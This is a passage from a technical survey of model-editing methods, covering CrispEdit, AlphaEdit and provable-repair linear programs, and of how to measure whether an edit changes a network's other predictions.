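| Input eigenvalue 4 | 8 | 0.2 |
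| Input eigenvalue 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.005 |

CrispEdit blocks pairs, starting with the most curved, until the blocked pairs account for at least a chosen share γ of the total curvature. Here the first pair accounts for 95% of the total, so with γ = 0.9 CrispEdit blocks only that pair.

During an edit, the algorithm rewrites the target gradient in terms of these pairs, sets the blocked entries to zero and converts the result back:

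Q_proj = U_out((U_outᵀ·Q·U_in) ⊙ M)U_inᵀ

Q is the gradient for the weight matrix, U_in and U_out contain the eigenvectors, and M has a 0 for each blocked pair and a 1 for every other pair. The algorithm doesn't need to build the full projection matrix, which would be as large as G. In the opening example, the first weight accounts for 99% of the curvature, so setting γ = 0.9 changes the gradient from (2, 1) to (0, 1).

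The share γ determines which directions remain available but not how far the weights may move along them, so it is different from the tolerance ε in the constrained problem. In the opening example, a step of (0, −5) passes the projection but raises the retained loss by 1.25. Ikram and colleagues mention trust-region methods, which would limit step length, but their published algorithm has no such limit. It also uses Adam, which can partly undo the projection, as it can with GRE.

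### The sequential version

CrispEdit-Seq protects earlier corrections as well as the retained data. After each batch of 100 edits, it computes A and S on the edited examples and adds them to running averages. Later batches avoid directions that matter for earlier edits. The developer can delete the old edited examples, which is useful if they contain private information.

These statistics depend heavily on which tokens they include. When Ikram and colleagues computed them on the answers alone, the success rate was 12%, compared with 71% when they also included the questions. They aren't sure why, but suspect the cause is K-FAC's assumption that tokens are independent.

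### Why AlphaEdit searches a smaller space

Ikram and colleagues prove that any update in AlphaEdit's exact null space is also in the null space of G, if both use the same layer and the same retained data. The proof has three steps:

1. AlphaEdit's condition is ΔWa = 0 for every retained input a, so the layer's output doesn't change on those inputs.
2. The rest of the network receives the same numbers as before, so the final outputs don't change either. In terms of the Jacobian, JΔ = 0 for every retained example.
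3. G is an average of terms of the form JᵀH_out·J, so GΔ = 0 as well.

The reverse doesn't always hold. If a layer outputs logits for two classes, an update that adds 1 to both leaves the probabilities unchanged. CrispEdit's condition allows this update, but AlphaEdit's forbids it because the layer's output changes. Similarly, in the K-FAC table above, if AlphaEdit protects the input direction with an eigenvalue of 4, it rules out both pairs in that row, including one with a curvature of only 0.2.

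The proof shows only that AlphaEdit's space is a subset of the other, although the paper's summary calls it a strict subset. The two spaces can be equal, for example when the layer has a single output that is also the network's output and the loss is the squared error.

CrispEdit's larger space of allowed updates also has a weaker guarantee. AlphaEdit's exact condition preserves the retained outputs for an update of any size, while CrispEdit's condition preserves them only to second order. Suppose a retained input of 1 is multiplied by a weight of −1 and then passed through a ReLU, which outputs 0. A small change to the weight doesn't affect the output, so the curvature is zero and CrispEdit allows any change to the weight. Raising the weight by 0.5 leaves the output at 0, but raising the weight by 3 changes the output to 2.

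In practice, both methods use approximate null spaces, and Yang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's default projector blocks almost nothing on Llama 3. The theorem therefore can't explain why AlphaEdit does worse there. Ikram and colleagues give the more plausible explanation that AlphaEdit can make its edits only with a threshold so loose that the projection no longer protects the model's other abilities.

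### A test with the exact Hessian

To check the approximations, Ikram and colleagues used LeNet-5, an image classifier small enough for them to compute the Hessian. They trained it to 99% accuracy on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with five projections. For each projection, they varied γ and plotted accuracy on digits against accuracy on clothing.

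The exact Hessian gave the best trade-off, and the Gauss–Newton matrix was close behind. K-FAC and a corrected version of it did nearly as well as Gauss–Newton. Adam-NSCL's projection, which uses only the layer's inputs as AlphaEdit does, was clearly worse. This is good evidence that using information about the outputs helps. However, the networks were learning a whole second dataset, which is quite different from correcting a few facts. Ikram and colleagues also recalculated each projection whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%, which the algorithm for language models doesn't do.

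### 3,000 edits to Llama 3

In the main experiment, Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CrispEdit computed its curvature statistics on Wikipedia text and changed one matrix in each of five layers. The edited models generated their own answers, which another language model graded. The questions appeared either alone or with a short instruction to answer them (the question-answering context).

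The table also includes GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. LocBF-FT, the improved fine-tuning method from *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, trains a single well-chosen layer.

| Method | Success with context | Success without context | GSM8K | IFEval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.1% | 2.9% | 73.5% | 69.3% | |
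| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 76.0% | 67.9% | 4 min |
| CrispEdit-Seq | 71.1% | 72.8% | 74.0% | 70.2% | 44 min |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 45.5% | 47.7% | 7 h 19 min |
| LocBF-FT | 69.5% | 25.2% | 75.5% | 70.1% | 22 min |
| Fine-tuning, no projection | 46.8% | 9.9% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 5 min |
| UltraEdit | 20.0% | 22.7% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 3 min |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6% | 1.9% | 39.5% | 29.6% | 29 min |
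| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 9 h 27 min |
| MEND | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18.2% | 58 min |

The most informative comparison is with fine-tuning without the projection, which Ikram and colleagues use as the version of CrispEdit with no retained data. The projection raised edit success by 34 points and prevented a large fall on GSM8K. It probably raises success partly because a damaged model writes clean answers less reliably, even when it has learned the new fact.

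CrispEdit's small gain on GSM8K over the unedited model is probably chance. Each benchmark score comes from 200 questions, so its standard error is about three points. AlphaEdit's 28-point drop is far too large to be chance.

The advantage in success over AlphaEdit is less certain, because Ikram and colleagues chose γ separately for each dataset but left the other methods at their published settings. For ZsRE they used γ = 0.7, which had the highest success of the seven values they report. With γ = 0.9, success was 71.2%, only a point above AlphaEdit. The advantage in preserving abilities doesn't depend on the choice of γ on ZsRE, where the GSM8K score stayed at 73% or higher for every value. On CounterFact, however, γ = 0.5 blocked too little, and the GSM8K score fell to 43.5%.

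### Where other methods do better

AlphaEdit was clearly better on some tests without the context. The results below are for 3,000 edits to the same Llama model on CounterFact and on WikiBigEdit, another dataset of factual edits.

| Dataset | Method | Success with context | Success without context | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | CrispEdit | 79.4% | 38.4% | 76.5% |
| | CrispEdit-Seq | 66.5% | 39.1% | 73.0% |
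| | AlphaEdit | 74.9% | 50.5% | 37.5% |
| WikiBigEdit | CrispEdit | 77.0% | 28.4% | 74.0% |
| | CrispEdit-Seq | 66.7% | 40.8% | 73.0% |
| | AlphaEdit | 72.9% | 73.9% | 58.0% |

When WikiBigEdit questions were asked without the context, AlphaEdit gave the corrected answer 73.9% of the time, UltraEdit 55.4% and CrispEdit 28.4%. These results don't support Ikram and colleagues' description of CrispEdit as consistently the best at editing. CrispEdit may have scored lower than AlphaEdit because it trains on whole questions and answers, and so may depend more on their format. AlphaEdit changes what the model recalls at the subject's name, which is in the question with or without the context.

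Results were also mixed on the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. After 3,000 ZsRE edits, CrispEdit had the highest success rate with context, at 77.8%, but the model's score fell from 48.3% to 32.8% on IFEval and from 52% to 42% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. LocBF-FT had a success rate of 71.4% and preserved both scores better. On WikiBigEdit, LocBF-FT had a much higher success rate than CrispEdit (76.8% against 62.9%), but CrispEdit did slightly better on all five benchmarks.

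CrispEdit's strongest results came with more edits. After 10,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3, it succeeded on 77.4% of them with context and scored 71% on GSM8K. LocBF-FT's success rate fell to 53.5% and AlphaEdit's to 0.3%, and AlphaEdit scored zero on GSM8K. However, CrispEdit's success rate without context fell from 57.4% to 31.1%.

CrispEdit doesn't need a key for a named subject, so it can train on refusals just as it does on facts. The ICML 2026 abstract by Ikram and colleagues adds safety unlearning to the experiments and reports high success on both kinds of test.

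### How much retained data the projection needs

Ikram and colleagues repeated the ZsRE experiment with between 10 and 100,000 Wikipedia samples, keeping γ at 0.9.

| Retained samples | Success with context | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 57.5% | 48.8% |
| 50 | 69.8% | 74.0% | 68.3% |
| 100 | 74.2% | 75.0% | 68.1% |
| 500 | 78.4% | 75.0% | 72.3% |
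| 1,000 | 75.9% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| 10,000 | 71.2% | 73.0% | 68.4% |
| 50,000 | 71.0% | 75.5% | 68.9% |
| 100,000 | 69.9% | 72.0% | 68.3% |

Fifty samples were enough to preserve nearly all of the original performance on these two benchmarks, and using more than 500 lowered the success rate. A larger sample probably reveals more directions with some curvature, so the same γ blocks more of them. The main ZsRE experiment used 10,000 samples, with a lower γ to compensate.

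A sample of only a hundred Wikipedia passages can work because each passage contains many tokens, and because general skills such as writing fluent text presumably use the same directions on most inputs. The benchmarks mostly test such skills. A hundred passages can't represent every fact stored in a model, so this result doesn't show that the projection protects individual facts.

### Directions that are flat only on average

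G is an average over the retained examples, so it can show low curvature in a direction that strongly affects the loss on a few of them. Suppose one of 10,000 retained examples has a curvature of 100 in some direction, while the others have none. The average curvature is 0.01. Moving the weights by 0.5 in that direction raises the average loss by only 0.00125, but raises the loss on that one example by 12.5.

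Merullo and colleagues found evidence of this in OLMo-2, a language model with seven billion weights. They used K-FAC to sort parts of the weight matrices in three layers by curvature, kept the most curved parts, which held 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. The model then reproduced only 3.4% of a set of passages it had memorised, down from 99.9%.

The edit affected other abilities unevenly. The edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on recalling facts and 66% to 74% on maths. On one word problem, it followed the same steps as the original model but wrongly added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. Accuracy barely changed on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on rarer ones, such as a company's chief executive.

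CrispEdit makes its edits in these flat directions. Adding a limited update is much less disruptive than deleting everything in them, and CrispEdit's GSM8K scores on Llama 3 show that a model can still do arithmetic after editing. CrispEdit preserved facts about similar subjects less well. On a CounterFact test that supplied the correct answer's earlier tokens, locality fell from 89.4% to 55.2% after 3,000 CrispEdit edits, compared with 69.1% for AlphaEdit and 47.9% for fine-tuning without the projection. Editing in directions of low average curvature seems to protect widely used skills much better than neighbouring facts.

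### Large and repeated steps

A quadratic approximation of the loss is reliable only near the weights where the editor computes it. Suppose the retained loss along one weight is 0.05w² + w⁴. At w = 0, the curvature is 0.1, and the w⁴ term doesn't affect the gradient or Hessian, so the approximation is 0.05w². For a step of 0.1, it predicts a rise of 0.0005, close to the true 0.0006. For a step of 1, it predicts 0.05, while the true rise is 1.05.

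Many continual-learning methods rely on such approximations. *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2020) treats their penalties as stored second-order approximations of the old loss, which it assumes are accurate. In tests on five tasks made from CIFAR-10, *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) found the approximation reasonably accurate in a large region around the minimum. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) found it generally more accurate with low learning rates, which keep the weights close to their starting point, and found that it broke down farther from that point. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cautions that the benefits of reducing curvature are not guaranteed outside the region where the approximation holds.

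These tests don't establish how far an editor can safely move a language model's weights. That distance depends on the network, the data and the direction of the change, and CrispEdit's projection doesn't estimate it.

Repeated edits can do serious damage even if the loss is exactly quadratic. In the opening example, ten steps of (0, −0.5) raise the retained loss a hundred times as much as one step does. The retained loss grows more slowly when the steps go in different directions, but a projection that allows edits in a direction does not prevent repeated edits in that direction.

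CrispEdit-Seq adds the curvature of past edits to its averages, which should discourage some of this repetition. But it computes the retained-data statistics only once, at the original weights, so they can become outdated like GRE's anchor gradient. Replaying old examples avoids this problem. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) points out that replay's accuracy depends on how well the stored examples represent the old data, not on how close the weights are to an earlier point. Since a few hundred samples seem to be enough for CrispEdit's projection, recomputing its statistics every few batches, as in the LeNet experiment, might be a practical compromise.

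## Can an edit be proved to leave retained predictions unchanged?

An edit can be proved to preserve predictions on a finite list of retained examples, and sometimes on small regions of inputs around them. The projections in GRE, AlphaEdit and CrispEdit do not provide such a proof because they are approximate in practice. Sotoudeh and Thakur (*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, 2021) instead write every required prediction as an inequality. A solver either returns an edit that satisfies all the inequalities or proves that no edit of the kind it searched for does.

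One can check any edit on listed examples, whichever method made it, by running the edited network on them. For these examples, provable repair has the advantage of searching for an edit that will pass the check. A region contains infinitely many inputs, so testing them one by one can't establish that the edit is safe there.

### Separating the switches from the values

A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive. Its weights determine both when it is on and what it outputs then, so the effect of an edit is hard to calculate.

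A small network adapted from Sotoudeh and Thakur's example has one input x and two units:

output = u − v, with u = max(0, x − 1) and v = max(0, x)

At x = 0.75, u is off and the output is −0.75. Doubling the weight on x in u gives max(0, 2x − 1), which is on whenever x is above 0.5. The output at 0.75 then rises to −0.25, although u contributed nothing to it before the edit.

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by keeping two copies of the weights in what they call a decoupled network. The first copy runs as before and records which units are on. The second copy computes the output, but takes its on and off settings from the first. The two copies are identical before any edit, so the decoupled network starts with the same outputs as the original. An edit changes only the second copy, so it never turns a unit on or off.

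Suppose the edit changes one layer of the second copy by Δ. The layers before it pass on the same numbers as before, and the edited layer's output is linear in Δ. Each later layer multiplies by fixed weights and fixed switches, which keeps the result linear. For any input x, therefore,

f(x; Δ) = f(x) + J·Δ

where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the layer's weights. GRE relies on a similar formula as an approximation for small steps, but here it is exact for a change of any size. It also holds for smooth activation functions such as tanh, if the second copy replaces each curve by its tangent line at the point the first copy computes. Changing two layers at once would multiply one change by the other, and the formula would no longer be linear.

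### The smallest edit as a linear program

Since the predicted class is the one with the highest score, the editing problem is

minimise ‖Δ‖ subject to s_y(x) − s_c(x) ≥ m for every listed x and every class c other than y

where s_y and s_c are scores after the edit and m is a small margin that rules out ties. For a retained example, y is the class the network predicted before the edit, and for the target example it is the desired class. The scores are linear in Δ, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that solvers can handle in polynomial time. The size of Δ can be the sum of the absolute weight changes or the largest single change.

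With ten classes, constraining one example's predicted class takes nine inequalities, one for each other class. Keeping the predicted classes of 1,000 retained examples takes 9,000, and correcting the target takes nine more. A stricter version could limit the change in every score on the retained examples to at most τ, which takes 20 inequalities per example, two per score. The cross-entropy loss on any retained example could then rise by at most 2τ.

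In the small network, suppose the output at x = 1.5 should rise from −1 to at least −0.2, and the output at x = 0.5 should stay at −0.5. Two equally small edits to the first layer meet the first requirement. One lowers the weight on x in v by 0.53, and the other raises the weight on x in u by 0.53. The first edit would move the output at x = 0.5 to about −0.23. The second would not change it, because u is off there, so only the second edit meets both requirements.

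The example also shows a drawback of decoupling. After this edit, u still turns on at x = 1, but its value there is 0.53 instead of zero, so the output jumps from −1 to about −0.47 as x passes 1. An ordinary ReLU network has no such jumps.

### What an infeasible result proves

If the solver finds the inequalities infeasible, no change to the chosen layer of the decoupled network can satisfy them. This proof doesn't cover changes to other layers or to several layers at once. It also doesn't generally cover the same layer of the ordinary network, because an edit there can also move the points at which units switch on.

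Suppose the retained inputs in the small network are 1.2 and 1.4, both with an output of −1, and the output at 1.5 should again rise to −0.2. Both units are on at all three inputs, so any change to the second copy adds a straight line to the output over these inputs. A line that is zero at 1.2 and 1.4 is also zero at 1.5, so the program has no solution. But the correction is possible in the ordinary network, by changing v to max(0, 1) and u to max(0, 8x − 11.2), which is zero up to x = 1.4. The three outputs are then −1, −1 and −0.2.

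The last layer is an exception if no activation function follows it, because changing that layer can't switch any units. The decoupled and ordinary networks are then equivalent, so the proof of infeasibility applies to both.

Gradient descent can't show that an edit is infeasible, because a failed run might have worked with a different step size. In one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiments, which required correct predictions on 752 photographs, the solver found an edit in seven of ten layers, proved that no edit to two others could meet the constraints, and ran out of time on one. An editor can use such results to choose a different layer or relax some constraints.

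### Listed points and regions

Constraints at listed points don't limit how the network changes between them. To cover a region, Sotoudeh and Thakur use the fact that a ReLU network is linear on each piece of the input space where the same units are on. If the scores satisfy the inequalities at every corner of a piece, they satisfy them throughout the piece. Editing the second copy doesn't move the pieces, so constraints at their corners are enough.

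In the small network, the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 contains two pieces that meet at 1. The program needs one constraint at 0.5 and one at 1.5. It needs two at 1, one for each piece, because the edited output may jump there.

The number of pieces grows quickly with the dimension of the region. Sotoudeh and Thakur compute them only along lines and on flat two-dimensional slices. Their method can handle a line from one image to another, but a box around a 784-pixel image has far too many dimensions.

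### Experiments on small networks

The largest network they repaired was SqueezeNet, an image classifier, which they corrected on photographs that such classifiers often get wrong. They also repaired a digit classifier to recognise a digit under any amount of fog along the line from a clear image to a foggy one. The third network advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, and they repaired it on ten two-dimensional slices of its five-dimensional input space.

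| Network | Weights | Required predictions | Time | Drawdown | Drawdown with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 727,626 | 752 photographs | 8 min 28 s | 5.3 | 13.4 to 15.4 |
| Digits, second layer | 88,010 | 100 lines (16,024 corners) | 10 min 56 s | 2.4 | 3.2 to 31.4 |
| Digits, third layer | 88,010 | 100 lines (16,024 corners) | 18 s | 5.9 | 3.2 to 31.4 |
| Aircraft, last layer | 13,350 | 10 slices (over 150,000 corners) | 21 s | 0 | 11.9 |

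All the repairs satisfied their constraints, but SqueezeNet still lost accuracy on the roughly 500 ordinary photographs used to measure drawdown. The proof didn't cover these photographs because they were not in the program. Sotoudeh and Thakur relied on the small size of the edit to protect them. Adding other ordinary photographs as constraints would have guaranteed the predictions on those added photographs and might have reduced the drawdown.

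The SqueezeNet result is also somewhat optimistic, because it is for the layer with the lowest drawdown, chosen on the same photographs used to measure it. Trying all ten layers one after another took over four hours. On the digits, a well-tuned fine-tuning run took 1.6 seconds and raised accuracy on other foggy digits by 60 points, compared with 43 to 46 for provable repair. Its drawdown was 3.2 points, and it gave no guarantee about the rest of each line.

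The aircraft experiment is the closest to constrained editing with retained data. The original network was wrong at only three of the points sampled from the slices, so nearly all the constraints preserved answers that were already right. Fine-tuning on the sampled points left 181 of them wrong. Provable repair also preserved all 5,466 correct answers in a separate test set and corrected 5,176 of 5,466 further errors, though its proof covered neither set. An earlier exact method that worked on the ordinary network could repair only three points of this network after running for days.

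### Keeping the original architecture

A decoupled network needs two sets of weights and special code to run it. APRNN, the method in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023), edits an ordinary network with a single set. For every listed input, it adds inequalities that keep each unit on the same side of its switching point as before the edit. When these inequalities hold, the network's outputs for those inputs are linear in the weights of one layer together with the biases (the constants each unit adds) of that layer and all later ones.

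These extra inequalities can greatly enlarge the program. If 500 units follow the point where editing starts, 1,000 retained examples need 500,000 inequalities to keep the switches fixed, in addition to the 9,009 for the predictions. The extra inequalities also rule out some valid edits. The ordinary edit that worked for inputs 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 turns u off at the first two, which APRNN would forbid if it kept the original switches. An infeasible result from APRNN therefore proves less about the layer than one from a decoupled network, except where no switches are involved.

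In an ordinary network, constraining the output at the corners of a region is not enough, because the edit can create a bend between the corners. Tao and colleagues give an example in which the output should stay between 0 and 0.4 for all inputs from 1.5 to 3. Repairing the two ends gives outputs of 0.35 and 0.4 there, but 0.53 at an input of 2. APRNN first changes the weights so that the network is linear over the whole interval, and then repairs the ends.

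Tao and colleagues report that APRNN is faster and generalises better than the decoupled method, and that it can repair image classifiers as large as ResNet152. To handle a region of inputs, however, APRNN requires a list of all the region's corners, and a box around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ of them.

Another approach keeps the existing weights and adds a correction that acts only near the error. *Neural network editing* (Fu, 2024) presents a repair method that makes only this kind of local change and guarantees that the faulty behaviour disappears. This would suit constrained editing well, because inputs far from the target would keep their outputs. But REASSURE, an earlier tool of this kind by Fu and Li, needs a separate patch network for every faulty linear piece, and Tao and colleagues found that its guarantees can fail.

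### Bounds over whole regions

The PREPARED method in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) calculates lower and upper bounds for every unit over the whole region, instead of listing corners or pieces. It expresses these bounds in terms of the weights it may change, then requires the lower bound on the correct class's score to exceed the upper bound on every other class's score.

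Suppose an editable weight w multiplies an input x that can take any value from 1 to 3. The largest possible product is the greater of w and 3w, so an upper bound b must satisfy b ≥ w and b ≥ 3w, which are both linear. In later layers the method changes only the biases, because the product of a variable bound and a variable weight would not be linear.

Treating units separately can make the bounds wider than necessary. If two units both output x, and x lies between 1 and 3, their difference is always zero, but treating their ranges separately allows any difference from −2 to 2. PREPARED can therefore fail to find an edit that exists.

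On problems from a 2022 competition for verifying neural networks, PREPARED made all 423 edits that had to satisfy a single property, each within 45 seconds. The better of two alternatives, which combined an existing editor with a verifier, made 185, taking up to ten minutes each. The competition has no data for measuring accuracy, so these results don't show how much the edits damaged other predictions.

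Tao and Thakur measured accuracy in other experiments, where each edit had to guarantee the correct class for every input within a small distance of a listed image or sentence.

| Network | Regions | Time | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 17.2 million weights | 50 images | 88 s | 79.2% → 75.3% | 75.8% → 71.5% |
| TinyImageNet classifier, 51.9 million weights | 50 images | 663 s | 28.9% → 28.2% | 20.5% → 16.8% |
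| BERT sentiment classifier, 12 layers | 66 sentences | 981 s | 84.1% → 83.5% | not reported |
| Same BERT model, larger regions | 26 sentences | 326 s | 84.1% → 82.4% | not reported |

Certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier can prove that the right prediction holds throughout a region of the same size, fell by about four percentage points on both image classifiers. Many other images therefore lost their guarantees when the 50 images gained theirs.

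The regions were also very small. On CIFAR-10, each pixel value could change by at most half the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Such a region contains no 8-bit image other than the original, so in practice the guarantee is close to a guarantee for only the listed points.

The BERT experiments come closer to preserving old predictions. Before editing, the verifier had already certified 60 of the 66 sentences in one experiment and 24 of the 26 in the other, so most of the constraints protected existing behaviour. PREPARED kept all of these guarantees and added the missing ones, but test accuracy fell by 0.6 and 1.7 points respectively.

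### What ProGrad guaranteed for Llama 3 and Qwen 3

*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) applies linear programming to language models, but it constrains the gradients of an output with respect to the input rather than the predictions. These gradients show how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. Like APRNN, the paper's method, ProGrad, holds the switches fixed, which makes the gradients linear in the weights of one layer.

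Tao and Thakur edited Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B using sentences from SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They chose sentences that the small model misclassified and a larger model from the same family got right. For each sentence, they computed Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one and scores each token's influence on the answer. They constrained the small model's scores to match the larger model's.

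The guarantee was that, for each of the 100 or 200 listed sentences, every token's score was within 0.05 or 0.1 of the larger model's after the scores in each sentence were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It didn't require the edited model to classify those sentences correctly, and it didn't cover predictions on any other text.

| Model | Sentences | Tolerance | Validation accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
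| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 0.05 | 60.55% → 60.67% | 9 min |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 200 | 0.1 | 60.55% → 59.63% | 10 min |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 0.05 | 85.89% → 88.19% | 28 min |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 200 | 0.1 | 85.89% → 88.07% | 32 min |

ProGrad met every constraint, and sentiment accuracy changed little or improved. Two kinds of fine-tuning met between 30% and 67% of the constraints, but they were a weak baseline. In six of the eight fine-tuning runs, validation accuracy was either 49.08% or 50.92%. These add up to 100%, which suggests that each of these models predicted the same label for every sentence. Tao and Thakur selected the runs that satisfied the most constraints, not the most accurate ones. They report no tests of the edited models' other abilities.

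### How far the method scales

ProGrad can handle models with over a billion weights because the size of its linear program depends on the layers it edits, not on the size of the whole model. But it can only edit layers that form a ReLU network at the end of the model, so it cannot edit the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, where ROME and AlphaEdit make their factual edits. In both language models, Tao and Thakur edited only the output head, the final matrix that turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each token.

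ProGrad can also include constraints on outputs, so a program could in principle preserve a language model's predictions on a list of retained texts. The main obstacle is the number of inequalities. If the model chooses among 100,000 tokens, preserving one predicted token requires 99,999 inequalities, so preserving 1,000 predicted tokens requires about 100 million. If the output head has 2,000 inputs, the program also has 200 million unknown weight changes.

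Most of the inequalities would probably make no difference, because few tokens come close to being the top prediction. An editor could start with inequalities for only the ten highest-scoring alternatives to each retained prediction, solve that smaller program, and run the edited model on the retained texts. Wherever another token had become the top prediction, the editor would add an inequality and solve again. Repeating this until no prediction changed would give the same guarantee as the full program. Restricting the edit to the output head's rows for a few tokens would also reduce the number of unknowns, but it would make it more likely that the program has no solution.

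## Do stable results on retained data show that nothing else has changed?

Even a proof that an edit preserves every retained prediction covers only the retained inputs. People may later send different inputs, and the test may miss a change that users would notice. A stable result can also be a fault, because some predictions about related facts should change along with the edit.

### What held-out examples can show

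Held-out examples are examples that played no part in making or choosing the edit. Suppose a tester draws 300 of them at random from the inputs that users send, and compares the model's predictions before and after the edit. If the edit flips a share p of all predictions, the chance of seeing no flips in the sample is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If an edit flips (changes) 1% of predictions, a random sample of 300 examples has about a 4.9% chance of containing no flips. A tester who sees no flips in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below about 1%. With no flips in n examples, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 examples.

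A flip rate of 1% can still matter. A service that answers a million questions a day would give 10,000 changed answers daily, and the bound doesn't measure how serious the changes are.

Requiring zero flips also rejects many good edits. An edit with a true flip rate of 0.2% has a 45% chance of flipping at least one of 300 examples. Testing 1,000 examples and allowing up to four flips gives the same 1% bound, and an edit with a 0.2% flip rate passes about 95% of the time.

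The calculation fails if the examples were used to make the edit. An edit that had to preserve 300 predictions will preserve them even if it changes others. For example, PREPARED's edits to BERT kept every existing guarantee on the listed sentences but lowered accuracy on other sentences.

Using the retained examples to choose between edits causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings, each of which flips 1% of predictions, and keeps any that shows no flips on the same 300 examples. If the settings flip different predictions independently, the chance that at least one shows no flips is about 63%.

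The bound also applies only to the mixture of inputs that was sampled. If 2% of questions are in Hindi and an edit flips half of those and nothing else, the overall flip rate is 1%. A sample of 300 would contain about six Hindi questions, too few to estimate their flip rate well. Bounding the rate for Hindi at 1% takes about 300 Hindi questions.

Tests on image classifiers support this concern. In *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested edited classifiers on corrupted photographs, such as blurred ones, and on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of familiar objects. The edited models tended to be less robust than the originals, though edits that changed only a small part of the network generally did less harm. As the researchers gradually moved the weights from their original to their edited values, accuracy on ImageNet-R mostly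 fell.

### Tests that supply part of the answer

Many papers on language models test answers by teacher forcing. For each token of the correct answer, the tester gives the model the question and the preceding correct tokens, then checks whether the model predicts that token. In free generation, the model starts with only the question and continues from its own tokens until it produces a stop marker.

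Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked whom Grete Stern married. If the edited model begins its answer with "Pablo", a teacher-forced test marks that word wrong, then supplies "Horacio" and gives the model credit for predicting "Coppola" next. The score is 50% (counting each name as one token), although a user would have read the wrong name.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets and tested six editors on three language models with seven or eight billion weights. They edited a model only on questions it had answered wrongly, and started from the original model each time.

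Under the usual test, the average success rate was 95.6%. The researchers then put an ordinary task instruction before each question, let the model answer freely and had a second language model grade the whole reply. Average success fell to 38.9%. The same change of test also lowered success from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so the new questions weren't the main cause of the drop.

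Yang and colleagues also varied parts of the test separately, using 3,000 of their questions and a Llama 3 model. The rows below show their results, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and WISE and GRACE store corrections in added memory modules.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual teacher-forced test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
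| Add a task instruction | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Generate freely, cut at the correct length | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Grade the answer instead of counting matching tokens | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Let the model stop by itself | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0% |

For every editor except GRACE, the largest drop in score came from letting the model generate text until it stopped on its own. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something irrelevant or false. One model repeated Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name over and over when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. The strict grading therefore understates how often an edit stored the new fact, but it is closer to what a user would see.

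Teacher forcing can also hide damage to unrelated answers. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another and then tested Llama 3 on unrelated questions. With WISE, locality was 74% under the usual teacher-forced test but 10% in free generation. GRACE had perfect locality but corrected only about 2% of the target questions. In free generation, the average success rate across the study's three models was about 40% for FT-M and 3% for the other editors.

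These editors date from 2021 to 2024, and newer ones can do much better under a realistic test. For example, CrispEdit reached 80% success on ZsRE when the edited model generated its answers freely. A high success rate from a teacher-forced test is still weak evidence that a correction will work in use.

### General ability after many edits

A test of individual facts can also miss a decline in skills such as arithmetic and reading. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, edited several language models one fact at a time and tested their knowledge, maths, common sense, reading and safety. With most editing methods, a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights kept its abilities only for the first 20 or so edits, but one method, PMET, did little harm even after hundreds of edits. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models responded to any input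 with an empty string or random characters.

Safety scores also generally declined, although many had risen after 100 edits. They may have risen because a damaged model answers at random. On a test with two possible answers, such as ToxiGen, random answers score about 50%, which can be higher than the score of a working model that makes systematic mistakes. A higher score on one benchmark therefore does not prove that a model has become safer.

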